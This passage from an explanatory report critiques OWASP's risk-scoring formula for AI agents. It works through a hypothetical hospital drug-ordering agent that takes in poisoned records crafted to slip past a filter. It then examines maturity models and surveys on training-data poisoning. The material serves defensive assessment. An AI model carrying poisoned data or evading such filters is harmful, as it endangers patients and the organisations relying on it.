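10 − B is the gap between the base score and the maximum, and a more powerful agent adds a larger share of that gap to the score. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 if the organisation's defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

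Suppose the hospital's agent orders drugs by itself. It gets 1 for acting without approval, 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language and 1 for remembering patients between sessions. It gets 0.5 each for its limited set of tools, its narrow use of context, the variation in its answers and its patchy logs. It gets 0 for each of the three remaining factors, which are changing its identity, working with other agents and modifying itself. F is therefore 5. With B at 7.1, T at 0.97 and no defences, the score is 8.5. The table shows how the score changes when the assessor changes one judgement at a time.

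| Judgement | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8.5 | High |
| A doctor approves every order | 8.2 | High |
| The attack is only theoretical | 7.8 | High |
| The damage to integrity is limited | 7.6 | High |
| The hospital's defences are partial | 7.1 | High |
| The hospital's defences are strong | 5.7 | Medium |
| All of these changes, with strong defences | 4.2 | Medium |

The assessor's view of the defences matters most. OWASP tells assessors to assume there are none unless the organisation can demonstrate some, and counts defences as strong only if someone has validated them and can enforce them consistently. These conditions are sensible but hard to meet for poisoned data. The hospital might validate a filter against known attacks, claim strong defences and report 5.7. But if the clinic had designed its records to get past that filter, the correct score would be 8.5.

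Requiring the doctor's approval for drug orders lowers the score by only 0.3, as much as deleting the agent's memory would, because every factor has the same weight. An assessor could also count the approval as a partial defence, which would lower the score to 6.8, but that would count the same safeguard twice.

The formula also gives odd results. If the assessor decides that the false records do no damage to integrity, B is 0 but the score is still 4.9. That score reflects only the agent's power, since there is no flaw to measure. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, but in the example strong defences bring the final score down to 5.7, below the base score of 7.1.

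OWASP's scores show an order of severity, and the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore advises against averaging scores, and says that 9.4 and 9.7 should count as equal because both are Critical. This is good advice, but the formula itself adds up ten rough ratings as if all their steps were equal. A small change in one rating can also move a score into a different category. With partial defences, the example scores 7.1, which is High. If the assessor lowered one of the ten factors by half a point, it would score 6.9, which is Medium.

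OWASP calls the 0.67 figure for strong defences provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. Until then, the scores are best treated as a structured record of an assessor's opinions. A manager who receives a score should also ask for the base score, the ten ratings and the evidence behind the claimed defences. If two assessors disagree, they can then find out where their judgements differ.

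The system also helps managers decide what to fix. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 once the agent's capabilities are counted. In such cases it recommends restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or requiring human approval, before trying to repair the flaw. This suits poisoned data well, because the hospital might need months to find the clinic's false records but could block the agent's drug orders today.

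### Maturity models

A maturity model describes a security programme as a whole. Companies have used one such model, BSIMM, for software security since 2009. Assessors interview a company's staff and record which of more than 100 activities the company carries out, grouped into 12 practices such as training, code review and penetration testing. The company can then compare its results with others in its industry.

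BSIMM sorts activities into three levels by how common they are among the companies assessed, with the most common at level 1 and the rarest at level 3. Managers may mistake these for levels of protection, but an activity may be rare either because it is advanced or because most companies have found that it isn't worth the money.

Managers mainly need to know whether organisations with higher maturity suffer fewer breaches, which BSIMM's records of activities cannot show. To find out, researchers would have to follow many organisations for years and compare breaches at mature and less mature ones of similar size and industry. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for poisoned training data.

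Even that comparison could mislead, because a mature organisation is probably better at noticing attacks. Suppose poisoning affects 5% of mature hospitals and 10% of other hospitals each year, and that the mature hospitals notice 80% of cases while the others notice 20%. Then 4% of the mature hospitals would report poisoning, compared with 2% of the others, so their risk would appear twice as high when it is actually half as high.

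Researchers could get around this by planting harmless marked records in each hospital's incoming data, with permission, and counting how many the staff caught. They could then see whether hospitals with high maturity ratings are better at detecting that kind of tampering, without waiting for real attacks.

### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys have found for years that organisations worry about poisoned data and feel unprepared for it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and poisoning worried more of the 28 than any other attack. Like the MIT Sloan team, the researchers collected opinions and did not test whether anyone could recognise altered data.

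In 2023, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They found no characteristics that predicted which organisations had faced threats. However, organisations tended to have more defences if they had already been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. The number of defences a company has may therefore reflect its experiences and fears more than its safety.

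Security companies also conduct polls, often with less care. NetSPI's *How Threat Actors Attack AI* describes one that a speaker took during a presentation to heads of security. Each question received 34 responses on average. Of those who responded, 82% were using AI in their business or planned to, only 9% felt confident about where their training data came from, and 63% had no specific measures to ensure its quality and consistency.

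Nine per cent of 34 people is three, and even if the audience had been a random sample of security chiefs, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 3% to 23%. NetSPI also reports that 91% were "unsure" about their data, but more than half of that group had said they were somewhat aware of its origins and needed to improve. The company sells security tests for AI models, so it benefits if potential customers feel unprepared. The answer about quality measures is probably the most informative, because the respondents knew whether they had any. If 63% had none, most of them had no systematic way to notice a change in their data, whoever had caused it.

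IO, a company that sells compliance software, ran a larger survey of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States for its *State of Information Security Report* in 2025. It reported that 26% of their organisations had suffered AI data poisoning in the previous year.

It is hard to see how so many of them could know. A company might have found altered records and traced them to an intruder, or a supplier might have warned it about a compromised data set. But a respondent might also have blamed poisoning for a model's strange answers, or have been thinking of a malicious software package, which news reports call poisoned too. If a share r of organisations has been poisoned, d is the share of victims that notice, and e is the share of the others that wrongly believe they are victims, then the survey will find

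$$r\,d + (1-r)\,e$$

A survey that reports only the share of organisations that believe their training data was poisoned cannot show whether attacks or false alarms are common, however many people take part. Suppose half of all organisations have been poisoned, half of the victims notice, and 1% of unaffected organisations wrongly believe they are victims. The survey result would be 25.5%. It would be the same if only 2% had been poisoned, half of those noticed, and a quarter of unaffected organisations were mistaken.

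It would help to ask respondents who said their organisation had been a victim which records had been altered, how staff found them, how the model's behaviour changed, and whether the change disappeared after retraining on clean data. A company that can answer all four questions has good evidence of an attack, while a "yes" from a company that can answer none should count for very little, even though its model may still have been poisoned.
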